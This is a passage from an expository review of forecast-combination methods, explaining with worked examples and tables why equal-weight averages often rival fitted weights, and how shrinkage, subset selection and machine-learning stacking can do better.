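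The total is 10, so the plain average has a noise variance of 10/16 = 0.625. Averaging only A and B gives 0.500, which is the best possible. If the shock has a variance of 1, the relative gain is 0.125/1.5, or 8.3%. With a shock variance of 3, it falls to 0.125/3.5, or 3.6%. Fitted weights break even at about 36 and 84 observations, respectively.

With no shock, the gain in this example would be 25%. Elliott proved that this is the maximum for four members under these restrictions, and that the maximum for three is 11%. Larger pools can have larger gains. The table shows the same calculation for six members with a noise variance of 1, with the redundant members treated as identical.

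| Useful members out of six | Gain with no shock | Gain with shock variance 1 | Gain with shock variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 33% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The large gains come from pools full of near-copies, which Elliott and Liao consider unlikely because anyone looking at the forecasts could spot the near-copies and ignore the extras. The gain also shrinks quickly if the useful members share some noise. With three members and no shock, it falls from 11% to just under 6% when the two useful members have a correlation of 0.3, and most correlations in the survey are higher than that.

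Elliott and Liao also drew correlations at random to measure the gains outside the worst case, keeping the three restrictions and giving the shock the same variance as each member's noise. For pools of four or more members, the great majority of the gains were below 5%. With seven members, nearly all were smaller than the expected penalty for fitting weights to 100 observations, and 90% were smaller than the penalty with 200.

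They also showed that if no source of noise affects more than a limited number of members, the noise in both the plain average and the optimal combination approaches zero as the pool grows, leaving only the shock. For example, suppose the members form a chain, and each one's noise has a correlation of 0.4 with its immediate neighbours' noise and zero with any other member's. The noise variance of the plain average is then 0.088 with 20 members and 0.018 with 100.

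The survey forecasters don't seem to meet this condition. If every pair had a correlation of 0.6, averaging any number of members would still leave a noise variance above 0.6. The worst case for averaging doesn't meet the condition either, and it shows that a large pool does not by itself make equal weights safe. As such a pool grows, the relative gain approaches the square of the redundant fraction, divided by the shock variance s². When s² is 1, the gain approaches 4% if a fifth of the members are redundant and 64% if four fifths are.

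### Outcomes that are hard to predict

In the four-member example, the gain fell from 8.3% to 3.6% when the shock grew, although the optimal weights stayed the same. In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) proved that the gain shrinks in this way for any noise covariance matrix, unless equal weights are already optimal.

Elliott illustrated this with simulations of three members. One had a noise variance of 1 and the other two had variances of 5, with covariances of 0.2 throughout. The optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, which are far from equal. In each run of 80 observations, Elliott fitted the weights to the first 40, forecast the next outcome, and refitted as each new observation arrived. The table compares the gain from known optimal weights, calculated from these variances, with the simulation results.

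| Standard deviation of the shock | Gain from known optimal weights | Gain from fitted weights | Runs in which a test rejected equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | 3.3% | −0.4% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.2% | −1.5% | 26% |
| 7 | 1.1% | −2.5% | 18% |

The fitted weights averaged close to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 in every row, so the forecaster was estimating the right quantities. The gain disappeared because the noise caused only a small part of the forecast errors. With a shock standard deviation of 4, a statistical test correctly rejected equal weights in 36% of the runs, yet the plain average was slightly more accurate overall. Strong evidence that the optimal weights are unequal therefore doesn't show that using unequal weights would add much accuracy.

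The result also suggests that weighting should help less at longer horizons, since more unforeseeable events can intervene. Elliott checked this on seven US economic series, combining three simple models to forecast one, two and four quarters ahead. In six series, fitted weights did worse relative to the plain average at four quarters than at one. Few of the differences were statistically clear, though, and some were too large for this explanation. A large shock can shrink the gain from weighting towards zero, but for GDP four quarters ahead, the plain average had a mean squared error 12.7% below that of the fitted weights, which probably has another cause. The optimal weights may have changed over time, or the overlap between successive year-ahead forecasts may have made them harder to estimate.

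### Discarding members and averaging the rest

Because dropping some members and averaging the others is best in the worst case, Elliott and Liao recommend searching for the best subset directly. The forecaster computes the plain average of every subset, including the full pool, and keeps the one with the lowest past error. With four members and at least two in each subset, there are only 11 averages to compare. Estimation error can still affect the choice of subset, but the forecaster no longer estimates a separate weight for each member.

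In simulations with five members, only two of which were useful, the subset method had a mean squared error of 1.522, compared with 1.563 for fitted weights and 1.655 for the plain average. The optimum was 1.500. When four of the five were useful, the plain average did best, with an error of 1.278 compared with 1.295 for the subset method.

On real forecasts, the method mainly protected against bad results. Elliott's earlier paper tested it on 9,015 groups of three from the US survey, each with at least 15 shared periods. The best-subset average beat the full average in 47% of the groups, so it had no general advantage. But it was the worst of the three methods in only 12%, compared with 29% for the full average and 59% for fitted weights.

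Diebold and Shin give similar advice in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, using a form of regression that sets some weights to zero and pulls the others towards equality. They found that, in hindsight, the best solution for the European Central Bank's survey discarded the vast majority of forecasters and averaged the rest. Simpler procedures that average a subset then outperformed both the mean and the median of the full panel. This supports equal weights among the remaining forecasters, but it fits poorly with the view that unequal weights have little to offer, since giving most forecasters a weight of zero is a large departure from the plain average.

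### Where the gain can be larger

Elliott and Liao's most doubtful restriction is the ban on negative optimal weights, which does not follow from the survey evidence. Suppose three members have equal noise variances, A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and C has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them. These values are all within the range that Elliott and Liao estimated. The optimal weights are ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓, because subtracting part of C removes noise that A and B share. If the shock variance and each member's noise variance are 1, these weights improve on the plain average by 3.8%, compared with 2.9% for dropping C and averaging A and B.

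Ruling out negative weights matters more in larger pools. When Elliott and Liao allowed negative weights in their random draws, the average gain with seven members rose from under 2% to 12%. Weights fitted to 100 observations then had a mean squared error of 1.398, compared with 1.469 for the plain average.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights arise when members have similar variances and highly correlated errors, which is how Elliott and Liao describe professional forecasters. With two members, the weaker one gets a negative weight if the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. If one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation 5% larger than the other's, that happens at any correlation above about 0.95.

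Radchenko and colleagues also reported that euro-area GDP growth fell outside the range of all the one-year-ahead forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey in 83% of periods. They took this as a reason to allow negative weights, since only a combination with a negative weight can fall outside that range. Elliott's model suggests instead that a large shock, which no weights could have anticipated, leaves every forecaster on the same side of the outcome. Forecasters would often miss together in either case, so the frequency of these misses cannot show which explanation is right. A better test is whether negative weights improve forecasts of outcomes that were not used to fit them.

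On that test, the results for the 16 quarters from spring 2014 favour allowing some negative weights. When negative weights were not limited, the one-year inflation forecasts had almost nine times the mean squared error of the plain average. Radchenko and colleagues tried five ways of limiting how negative the weights could be, choosing the limit from earlier data. All five beat the plain average at one year ahead for GDP growth, by 7% to 12%, and for unemployment, by 18% to 54%. For inflation, three of the five did worse. Sixteen overlapping year-ahead forecasts are not much evidence, but the unemployment gains are hard to reconcile with the view that unequal weights can gain only a few per cent.

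Large gains are also possible when one member is much better than the others or when the members have offsetting noise. Suppose two members have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of −1. Weights of ⅔ and ⅓, respectively, cancel the noise completely, while the plain average leaves a variance of 0.25. The plain average would also cancel the noise if the standard deviations were equal, so unequal weights help here only because the members differ in accuracy.

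*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combines a seasonal forecast of when a weather event will occur with a clearly less accurate subseasonal one. Equal weights did worse than most of the other combinations, even though the researchers had only 19 past forecasts and outcomes for fitting. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), by contrast, the members were two neural forecasters based on standard families of time-series models. A network trained to combine such models beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Pools of neural networks can include members of very unequal quality, so the survey evidence may not apply to all of them.

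Elliott and Liao's model also assumes that the members are unbiased. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) points out that machine-learning methods generally do not guarantee unbiased forecasts. If one of four members is too high by 4 on average and the others are unbiased, the plain average is too high by 1, which adds 1 to its mean squared error. A forecaster could remove this bias by giving the biased member no weight, or by estimating the bias and subtracting it while keeping the weights equal.

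## The view that weak tests and crude estimators create the puzzle

If unequal weights can improve forecasts by only a few per cent, a study needs a great many outcomes to detect the improvement. Some statisticians therefore attribute part of the puzzle to researchers' methods, arguing that the usual significance tests miss real improvements and that the usual ways of fitting weights lose gains that better ones would keep.

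### Why a better combination is hard to detect

To compare two combinations, researchers usually take the difference between their squared errors on each occasion, average it, and divide the average by its standard error. For two members, the error of the plain average is u − (½ − w*)d, where u is the error under the optimal weight w* and d is the difference between the members' forecasts. Its squared error exceeds that of the optimal combination by

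(½ − w*)²d² − 2(½ − w*)ud

On average, the term in d² equals the gain from optimal weights and the term in ud is zero. But when the gain is small, the term in ud varies far more from one occasion to the next. If u and d are independent, the average difference after P outcomes is about

½ √(P × g)

standard errors above zero, where g is the relative gain from optimal weights. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645 standard errors, so it has only an even chance of detecting the gain when P is about 11/g.

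In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 2, g is one seventh, and a test needs nearly 80 outcomes for an even chance of detecting the gain. With variances of 1 and 1.2, it needs more than 1,000. Fitted weights break even with the plain average after about 7 observations in the first case and about 95 in the second, so a forecaster can benefit from fitted weights for years before a test is likely to confirm the benefit.

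This calculation treats the members as fixed, but researchers usually estimate each member's parameters first and the weights afterwards. Frazier and colleagues showed that the standard test performs badly under this two-step procedure. For given members, the optimal weights minimise the combination's expected loss, so a small error in the weights raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that error. Researchers choose the members' parameters to make each member accurate on its own rather than to minimise the combination's loss, so a small error in those parameters changes the loss in direct proportion. If both errors are around 0.03, the members contribute uncertainty of the order of 0.03 and the weights only of the order of 0.001.

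Frazier and colleagues proved that the test's result depends on the gap between the benchmark's weights and the optimal ones. If the gap stays fixed as the sample size T grows, or shrinks more slowly than T^(−1/4), the test eventually finds the benchmark inferior. If the gap shrinks faster than T^(−1/4), the probability that the test finds the benchmark inferior goes to zero. Leaving out constants, T^(−1/4) is 0.18 for 1,000 observations and 0.10 for 10,000. The standard error of a fitted weight shrinks much faster, like T^(−1/2), which is 0.03 for 1,000 observations. So a researcher can have good evidence that the optimal weights are unequal and still find no significant difference in accuracy.

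Their simulations extended Smith and Wallis's by estimating each member's coefficient from the data, with half of each sample used for fitting and half for testing. When the optimal weight was 0.25, the test found the plain average inferior in fewer than half of the runs at every sample size below 1,000. The gain from using the optimal weight was probably not trivial. For example, autoregressive coefficients of 0.4 and −0.6 give an optimal weight of 0.25 and a gain of about 3%.

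The researchers also simulated a critical value that allows for the two-step fitting. In a setting where equal weights were slightly wrong, the standard test detected the difference in squared error in only 1% of runs, even with 5,000 observations, while the corrected test detected it in 65%. The corrected test is clearly better, but few forecasters would care about the difference it found, because by Bates and Granger's formula the plain average in that setting has a mean squared error only about 0.2% above the optimum.

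### Fitting members and weights together

Frazier and colleagues recommend choosing the members' parameters and the weights jointly, when feasible, to minimise the loss of the combined forecast. The joint fit can reach any solution that the two-step procedure can. With enough data, it therefore does at least as well, and strictly better unless both procedures lead to the same parameters.

They tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. They combined two models in which volatility changes from day to day, one with normally distributed shocks and one that allows more extreme shocks. They fitted everything on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and tested it on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave the actual return, so higher is better.

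| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Members fitted separately, equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Members fitted separately, fitted weights | 3.3459 |
| Members and weights fitted jointly | 3.3596 |

(The paper describes these as scores for the fitting period, but they presumably come from the test period, since fitted weights cannot lose to equal weights on the data used to fit them.)

The joint fit assigned about 1% more density to the actual returns than equal weights did (p < 0.0001). For the separately fitted members, fitted and equal weights did not differ significantly (p = 0.83).

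This is good evidence for joint fitting but weaker evidence for unequal weights. In the autoregressive simulation, a joint fit is a regression on the previous two values, which is the model that generated the data. With coefficients of 0.4 and −0.45, the joint fit lowers the mean squared error by about 13% compared with the plain average of separately fitted members. Equal weights can achieve the same result if one member forecasts 0.8 times the latest value and the other forecasts −0.9 times the value before it, because their plain average is then the true model's forecast. The gain comes from fitting the members jointly and hardly depends on the weights.

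Joint fitting is also often impractical. Researchers who combine professional forecasters' predictions cannot refit the forecasters, and Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that joint fitting is often difficult when the member models have many parameters.

### What weak tests leave unexplained

A weak test can make a gain statistically insignificant, but it does not reverse the gain's direction. Suppose optimal weights offer a gain of 10% and each study has 40 outcomes. The average difference is then one standard error above zero. Only about a quarter of studies would find a significant gain, but 84% would measure a lower error for the optimal weights. If fitted weights were generally better, they should therefore have the lower error in most studies, even if few of the differences were significant. In Elliott and Liao's groups of three forecasters, the plain average won about half the time.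 On the stock returns, fitted weights did slightly worse than equal weights, so a more powerful test would not have favoured them either.

In some studies, fitted weights do much worse than equal weights. Qian and colleagues combined 13 or 14 forecasters from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968 to 1990. Forecasts combined with ordinary regression weights had a mean squared error 64% to 117% above that of the plain average. Losses this large can come from estimation error but not from the low power of a test. For 14 forecasters, the penalty formula (m − 1)/(T − m) gives 163% with 22 quarters of data, roughly what the regression had at the start, and 18% with 88 quarters.

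The published record may still overstate how well the plain average performs. Qian and colleagues suspect that researchers highlight it when it wins and pass over it when its results are mediocre.

### Matching the best member or beating all of them

Qian and colleagues attribute much of the puzzle to using combination methods that don't suit the forecaster's aim. Sometimes one member is already about as good as any combination, and the forecaster should only try to match it. In other cases the members contain different information and a combination can beat them all, but trying to achieve this adds much more estimation error, as described earlier.

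They illustrated the difference with simulated regressions. In one, the outcome is the sum of one variable and noise, both with variance 1. One member uses that variable and the other always forecasts the historical mean. With plenty of data, the informed member has a mean squared error of 1.00 and the equal-weight average of the two has 1.25, so all the weight should go to the informed member.

In the other, the outcome is the sum of two independent variables plus noise, and each member sees only one of the variables. Each member has a mean squared error of 2.00, and the plain average lowers it to 1.50, the lowest error possible with weights that sum to one. But because each member forecasts a separate part of the outcome, adding the forecasts, with a weight of 1 on each, lowers the error to 1.00. A researcher who requires the weights to sum to one would wrongly conclude that nothing beats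 the plain average.

Qian and colleagues used AFTER to try to match the best member, and ordinary regression to try to beat every member. AFTER, which comes from Yang's 2004 paper, reduces a member's weight exponentially as its errors accumulate. In small samples, it did well when one member was best, but did worse than the plain average when the members had different information. When they had different information, regression beat the plain average only if the variables explained enough of the outcome. A study that tries only one of these methods can therefore find a "puzzle" that the other would have avoided.

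Forecasters seldom know which situation they are in. The multi-level method that Qian and colleagues propose combines the forecasts in three ways, by plain average, AFTER and regression, and then applies AFTER to the three results. In theory, its average squared error exceeds that of the best individual forecast by at most a term of order log(m)/T, and that of the plain average or the regression by at most a term of order 1/T. In the simulations, its performance was close to that of the right method for each situation.

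The table shows the results for the survey forecasters, averaged over horizons of one to four quarters. Each figure is a mean squared error divided by that of the plain average.

| Variable | Regression | AFTER | Multi-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 1.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Real GDP growth | 1.64 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The multi-level method works mainly as insurance. It kept AFTER's 10% gain for inflation and avoided nearly all of AFTER's loss for GDP growth. For two of the three variables, though, it was within 2% of the plain average, which is simpler to compute.

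Another of their experiments shows how much the plain average depends on removing the poor models first. They ranked 20 regression models and combined only the best. When they combined the best two, AFTER's mean squared error was less than 1% below the plain average's. With the best 16, it was 2.6% to 5.5% below, while the error from combining by regression was 14% to 16% above the plain average's.

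### Shrinking fitted weights towards equality

A forecaster can also compromise between fitted and equal weights by adding a penalty to the regression. Diebold and Shin call one version egalitarian ridge regression. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − Σᵢ wᵢfᵢₜ)² + λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/m)²

where fᵢₜ is member i's forecast for period t. As the penalty λ goes to zero, the weights approach those of ordinary least squares. As λ goes to infinity, every weight approaches 1/m. Diebold had proposed a Bayesian relative of this method with Pauly in 1990.

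For two members whose weights sum to one, the solution is

w = ½ + k(ŵ − ½), with k = TD / (TD + 2λ)

where ŵ is the least-squares weight and D is the average of d². The forecaster moves only a fraction k of the way from equal weights to the fitted one. Moving less reduces the estimation error but gives up more of the possible gain. The best compromise is k = Tg/(1 + Tg), which gives an expected mean squared error of about V*(1 + g/(1 + Tg)), where V* is the error under optimal weights. This is lower than the error of either the plain average or the fitted weight. The table applies the formulas to the two earlier examples, with 20 observations.

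| Error variances | Plain average | Fitted weight | Best shrinkage | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.74 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.799 | 0.17 |

When the members are similar, shrinkage avoids the loss from fitting mostly by keeping the weights nearly equal. It moves about a sixth of the way from the equal weight to the fitted one and beats the plain average by only 0.2%. Even that small improvement assumes the forecaster knows the best k, which depends on the unknown gain g.

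Researchers sometimes shrink the weights towards equality unintentionally. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025), which combines 90 methods of forecasting financial risk, points out that an ordinary penalty on the squared weights does this when the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Under those constraints, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when the weights are all equal.

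Diebold and Shin tested their methods on one-year-ahead growth forecasts by 23 respondents to the European Central Bank's survey. They fitted the weights on at most 20 quarters at a time, so there were more forecasters than observations and ordinary least squares had no unique solution. They scored the forecasts for 65 quarters, from late 2000 to 2016, and chose in hindsight the penalty that gave each method the best result. For egalitarian ridge regression, the best penalty was the largest one they tried, which made the forecast practically identical to the plain average, and both had a root mean squared error of 1.50.

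They did better with what they call the partially egalitarian LASSO, which has two penalties:

λ₁ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ₂ Σᵢ |wᵢ − 1/p|

Here p is the number of members with a non-zero weight. The λ₁ penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, and the λ₂ penalty pulls the others towards equality. Because the full problem is hard to solve, Diebold and Shin selected the members first and then shrank the weights of those that remained. This lowered the error to 1.40 and selected about three forecasters on average. When they used the ridge penalty to shrink the weights, the largest penalty value was again best, so the selected forecasters received equal weights.

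The reduction in mean squared error is 13%, but its p-value was 0.15, which fits the argument about weak tests. But the penalties were chosen in hindsight, which overstates the method's accuracy. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, added 36 later quarters of data, from 2017 to 2025. The method's root mean squared error in those quarters was only 0.5% below that of the plain average, or 4% below without the pandemic quarters of 2020, even though the penalties were again chosen in hindsight.

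Shin also had an AI coding agent search for a rule that would set the penalties from past data alone, and it tried 661 versions of the code in three searches. The search that stayed closest to the original method produced a rule that was 19% more accurate than the plain average on the original data but 9% less accurate on the later quarters. The most successful rule ranked the forecasters and corrected for bias. Its error was 49% lower than the plain average's on the original data and 19% lower on the later quarters, with a p-value of 0.13. This suggests that cruder methods miss some possible gains in accuracy, although Shin warns that the agent's language model may have contained some information about the later period.

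### Using current forecasts as well as past ones

The methods above learn weights only from past forecasts and outcomes. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also use the members' current disagreement. In the simplest version, the weights are non-negative, sum to one and minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ²(fᵢ − f̄)² + λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

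where f̄ is the plain average of the current forecasts. The target sᵢ is a weight based on past errors, calculated as if every pair of members had the same error correlation. A large λ therefore pulls the weights towards those suggested by past accuracy, not towards 1/m.

With λ at zero, members far from the current average get little weight. If the forecasts are 97, 99 and 104, the weights are about 0.09, 0.85 and 0.05, and the combined forecast is 99.1, close to the plain average of 100. Giving little weight to distant members thus keeps the combined forecast near the plain average, even when the weights are very uneven.

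Su and colleagues averaged six versions of the method and tested the result on two datasets. One contained forecasts of daily Walmart sales for 154 series from the 2020 M5 competition. They combined the forecasts of the top 5 to 50 teams, training on 21 days and testing on the next seven. The root mean squared error, scaled by that of a simple benchmark, was 2.3% to 6.2% lower than the plain average's, and the differences were statistically significant. The period used to rank the teams included the test week, so the pools contained fewer poor teams than a forecaster could have ensured in advance, though this applied to every method compared.

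The other dataset contained forecasts for the current and following quarter from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering 2000 to mid-2025. The gains over the plain average were modest but fairly consistent. The error was 4.1% lower for nominal GDP growth (p = 0.078), 5.7% lower for changes in unemployment (p = 0.020) and 2.5% lower for inflation (p = 0.005).

The choice of shrinkage target mattered a lot. A regression that shrank unrestricted weights towards zero had an error 24% to 554% higher than the plain average on the Walmart data, and 43% to 72% higher on the survey. Methods that relied on past accuracy alone beat the plain average in 13 of 15 comparisons on the Walmart data but in only one of nine on the survey. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance was a less reliable guide on the survey because forecasters kept joining and leaving the panel.

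## The view that learned weights win when data are plentiful

Past accuracy may also have been a better guide on Su and colleagues' Walmart data than on the survey because the Walmart data were more plentiful. The same teams forecast many series every day, while the survey yields one outcome per variable each quarter.

Machine-learning researchers emphasise the amount of data. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* that the early results favouring simple averages came from small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. A large retailer today can run the same models on thousands of products and fit one set of weights to all of them. The accuracy lost to estimation error is inversely proportional to the number of past outcomes, so with enough data fitted weights should beat equal weights even if the possible gain is small.

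### How stacking works

The usual way to fit weights in machine learning is stacking, which Wolpert introduced in 1992. The forecaster trains a second model, the stacker, to combine the members' forecasts using validation data, which the members were not trained on. A neural network can partly memorise its training data, so its forecasts of those data are more accurate than its forecasts of new data. A stacker fitted to the training data would therefore give too much weight to whichever member had memorised the most.

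With time series, the validation data must also come after the training data, or the members would learn from the future. Suppose a retailer forecasts daily sales 16 days ahead. Bosch and colleagues' procedure would work like this:

1. Set aside the last 16 days of every series as the test period, and divide the 80 days before it into five windows of 16 days.
2. Train all the members on the data before the first window, and have them forecast that window.
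3. Add the first window to the training data, train the members again, and forecast the second window. Continue until there are forecasts for all five.
4. Fit the stacker to the forecasts and outcomes from the five windows.
5. Apply the stacker to the members' forecasts for the test period.

The stacker can be a simple rule that picks the member with the lowest validation loss, a set of weights, or a nonlinear model such as a second neural network that takes the members' forecasts as inputs.

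### Greedy ensemble selection

In 2004, Caruana and colleagues proposed a popular way of finding the weights. The forecaster starts with an empty pool and adds one member at a time, choosing the one that gives the pool's plain average the lowest validation loss. A member can be added more than once, and after S additions its weight is the number of times it was chosen divided by S.

For example, suppose that in two validation periods member A has errors of −2 and 2, B has errors of 4 and −1, and C has errors of 6 and 6. Their mean squared errors are 4, 8.5 and 36, so the forecaster adds A first. Adding A again would leave the mean squared error at 4, and adding C would raise it to 10. Adding B gives average errors of 1 and 0.5, which lowers the mean squared error to 0.625, so the forecaster adds B next. Adding A a second time then lowers it to 0.5. After five additions the pool contains A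 three times and B twice, so the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which happen to be the best possible non-negative weights for these two periods.

Greedy selection never produces a negative weight and often leaves out weak members. It is the default in several automated forecasting packages, including the one described in AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*.

### Sharing weights across series, horizons and quantiles

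The retailer could use the same weights everywhere or let them vary. One member may be better for products that sell every day and another for products that sell rarely. A member may also be good one day ahead but poor two weeks ahead, or forecast the middle of the distribution well and the extremes badly. In the most general linear stacker, the forecast for series i, h steps ahead, at quantile level q, is

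Σₘ w(i, h, q, m) × f(i, h, q, m)

where f(i, h, q, m) is member m's forecast and w(i, h, q, m) is its weight. Sharing weights across series means using the same w for every i, and likewise for horizons and quantiles. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) studies weights that differ by quantile level, among other forms.

One of Bosch and colleagues' datasets shows how much the choice matters. It has 1,782 daily sales series and a 16-day horizon, so five validation windows provide 1,782 × 16 × 5 = 142,560 outcomes. The counts below are for 11 members and nine quantile levels.

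| Weights differ by | Number of weights | Outcomes available for each set of 11 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Member only | 11 | 142,560 |
| Member and quantile | 99 | 142,560 |
| Member and horizon | 176 | 8,910 |
| Member and series | 19,602 | 80 |
| Member, series, horizon and quantile | 2,822,688 | 5 |

(Each outcome helps to fit the weights for all nine quantiles.)

The earlier break-even rule applies to squared error, but it gives a rough idea of the penalty for estimating weights. Eleven weights that sum to one have 10 free coefficients. If all series share them, the penalty is about 10/142,560, or less than 0.01%. If each series has its own coefficients, the penalty is 10/80, or 12.5%. With no sharing at all, five outcomes cannot determine 10 coefficients.

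The first figure is too optimistic because the outcomes are not independent. All 142,560 come from the same 80 days, and a holiday affects most shops at once. Suppose the information about the weights from any two series on the same day has a correlation of just 0.05. The 1,782 series are then equivalent to only about 20 independent ones, since 1,782/(1 + 1,781 × 0.05) = 19.8. Over 80 days, that gives the equivalent of about 1,600 independent outcomes and a penalty of 0.6%. Fitted weights would still beat equal weights when the possible gain is only 1%, provided that the best weights in those 80 days are also the best afterwards.

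### Choosing how much to share

Sharing reduces estimation error but gives up whatever could be gained from weights tailored to each series or horizon. Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, proposed choosing the degree of sharing by its performance on validation data. They first proved that choosing among stackers in this way is fairly safe. In its simplest version, for K candidate stackers and n validation cases, the result is

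expected loss of the chosen stacker ≤ (1 + 2δ) × expected loss of the best stacker + C × log(1 + K)/√n

Here δ can be any positive number. C depends on how common very large losses are, and it grows as δ shrinks. The last term shrinks toward zero as validation data accumulate. It rises slowly with the number of candidates, since going from 10 stackers to 100 only roughly doubles the logarithm, from 2.4 to 4.6. A forecaster can therefore try many stackers without much risk of picking a bad one by luck. If the plain average is one of the candidates, the chosen stacker should not do much worse than the average.

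An earlier theorem by Van der Laan and colleagues covered only stackers whose weights were fixed in advance. To apply it to fitted weights, they had to restrict the possible weights to a finite grid, and the bound weakened as the grid became finer. Hasson and colleagues extended the result to families of stackers with continuous settings, which removed the need for a grid.

The theorem assumes that the validation cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that successive windows of a time series don't satisfy this, and use the theorem only as motivation for their forecasting method. The method chooses the weights that minimise

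L(w) + α₁H₁(w) + α₂H₂(w) + α₃H₃(w) + α₄ Σ|w|

where L is the quantile loss. H₁, H₂ and H₃ are penalties on weights that differ across series, horizons and quantiles. If α₁ is very large, all series share their weights, and if it is zero, each series has its own. The forecaster fits the weights to one validation window for many settings of α₁ to α₄, and keeps the setting that does best on the next window. The final weights come from refitting on that second window.

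They tested the method on five datasets with 321 to 9,535 series each. The six members were two classical statistical models, two neural networks, a method based on boosted decision trees, and NPTS, a simple method that draws its forecasts from past values. The table shows the quantile loss, averaged over five runs. "Separate weights" means no penalties, so each series, horizon and quantile has its own weights.

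| Dataset | Plain average | Median | Best member on validation data | Separate weights | Tuned sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.0616 | 0.0549 | 0.0560 | 0.0475 | 0.0494 |
| Store sales | 0.1556 | 0.1323 | 0.1201 | 0.1979 | 0.1663 |
| M4 daily | 0.0431 | 0.0351 | 0.0332 | 0.0280 | 0.0266 |
| Road traffic | 0.1458 | 0.1230 | 0.0987 | 0.0986 | 0.0940 |
| Wikipedia visits | 0.3866 | 0.3489 | 0.3339 | 0.3366 | 0.3187 |

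(The Wikipedia pool had only five members, because one of the statistical models had extremely large errors.)

On four of the five datasets, tuned sharing reduced loss by 18% to 38% compared with the plain average and by 9% to 24% compared with the median. These gains are far larger than the few per cent that economists expect from survey forecasters. Hasson and colleagues attribute the difference to the older literature's assumption that each member has the same weight everywhere.

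The table suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding poor members. Picking a single member on validation data also beat the plain average on all five datasets, so this pool was unusually bad for equal weights. On the M4 daily data, NPTS had a loss of 0.122, while the other five members had losses between 0.033 and 0.041, but the plain average gave NPTS a sixth of the weight. Picking one good member achieved 60% of the improvement that tuned sharing did.

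The results for separate weights are harder to explain. Each set of six weights was fitted to a single outcome, so according to the penalty formula they should have performed very badly, yet they beat the median on four datasets. One reason may be that the weights could not be negative and had to sum to one, which kept the combined forecast within the range of the members' forecasts.

On store sales, tuned sharing did 7% worse than the plain average and 26% worse than the median. These forecasts ran 90 days ahead, much further than in the other datasets, so the final weights came from one season and were applied to the next.

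Hasson and colleagues also added artificial noise to the members' forecasts. When the noise grew with the horizon, the plain average's loss on the electricity data rose from 0.062 to 0.567, while tuned sharing's rose only from 0.049 to 0.059. This shows that tuned sharing can find and avoid members that fail at particular horizons. However, the noise followed the same pattern in the validation and test windows, so the members' accuracy in the first was bound to predict their accuracy in the second.

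### A test on 50 datasets

Bosch and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 33 combination methods on 50 datasets. The datasets contain about 90,000 series and 110 million observations, on subjects such as electricity, traffic, retail sales and disease. The 11 members were:

- three statistical models, the simplest of which repeats the value from the previous season
- five neural networks trained separately on each dataset (DeepAR, PatchTST, TFT, TiDE and DLinear)
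- two models based on boosted decision trees
- Chronos-Bolt, a time-series foundation model, which is a network pretrained on many series that forecasts new ones without further training

The 33 methods included the mean and median of the members' forecasts, 18 linear stackers with different kinds of sharing, four nonlinear stackers, and a performance-based average, which calculates each member's weight directly from its validation loss. The best-performing version of this average makes each weight proportional to exp(1/L), where L is the member's share of the members' total loss. With 11 members, one whose loss is 10% below average gets more than three times the weight of an average member, and one with twice the average loss gets almost none.

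No single stacker did best on every dataset, so Bosch and colleagues also combined the stackers, a method they call multi-layer stacking. They fitted 14 stackers to the first four validation windows, weighted them by greedy selection on the fifth, and then refitted the stackers to all five windows. A simpler variant kept only the stacker that did best on the fifth window.

The table shows the average loss relative to the median of the members. The last column comes from a second experiment, run without the five strongest members.

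| Method | Quantile loss | Point error | Quantile loss with six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best member on validation data | 1.001 | 1.026 | 1.058 |
| Performance-based average | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Linear stacker | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear stacker | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.002 |
| Best stacker on validation data | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
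| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.947 |

Linear stacking lowered the quantile loss by 5.3% and the point error by 2.5%. Multi-layer stacking was barely better than linear stacking on quantile loss but clearly better on point error. It had the lowest quantile loss of the eight methods on 20 datasets and the lowest point error on 17.

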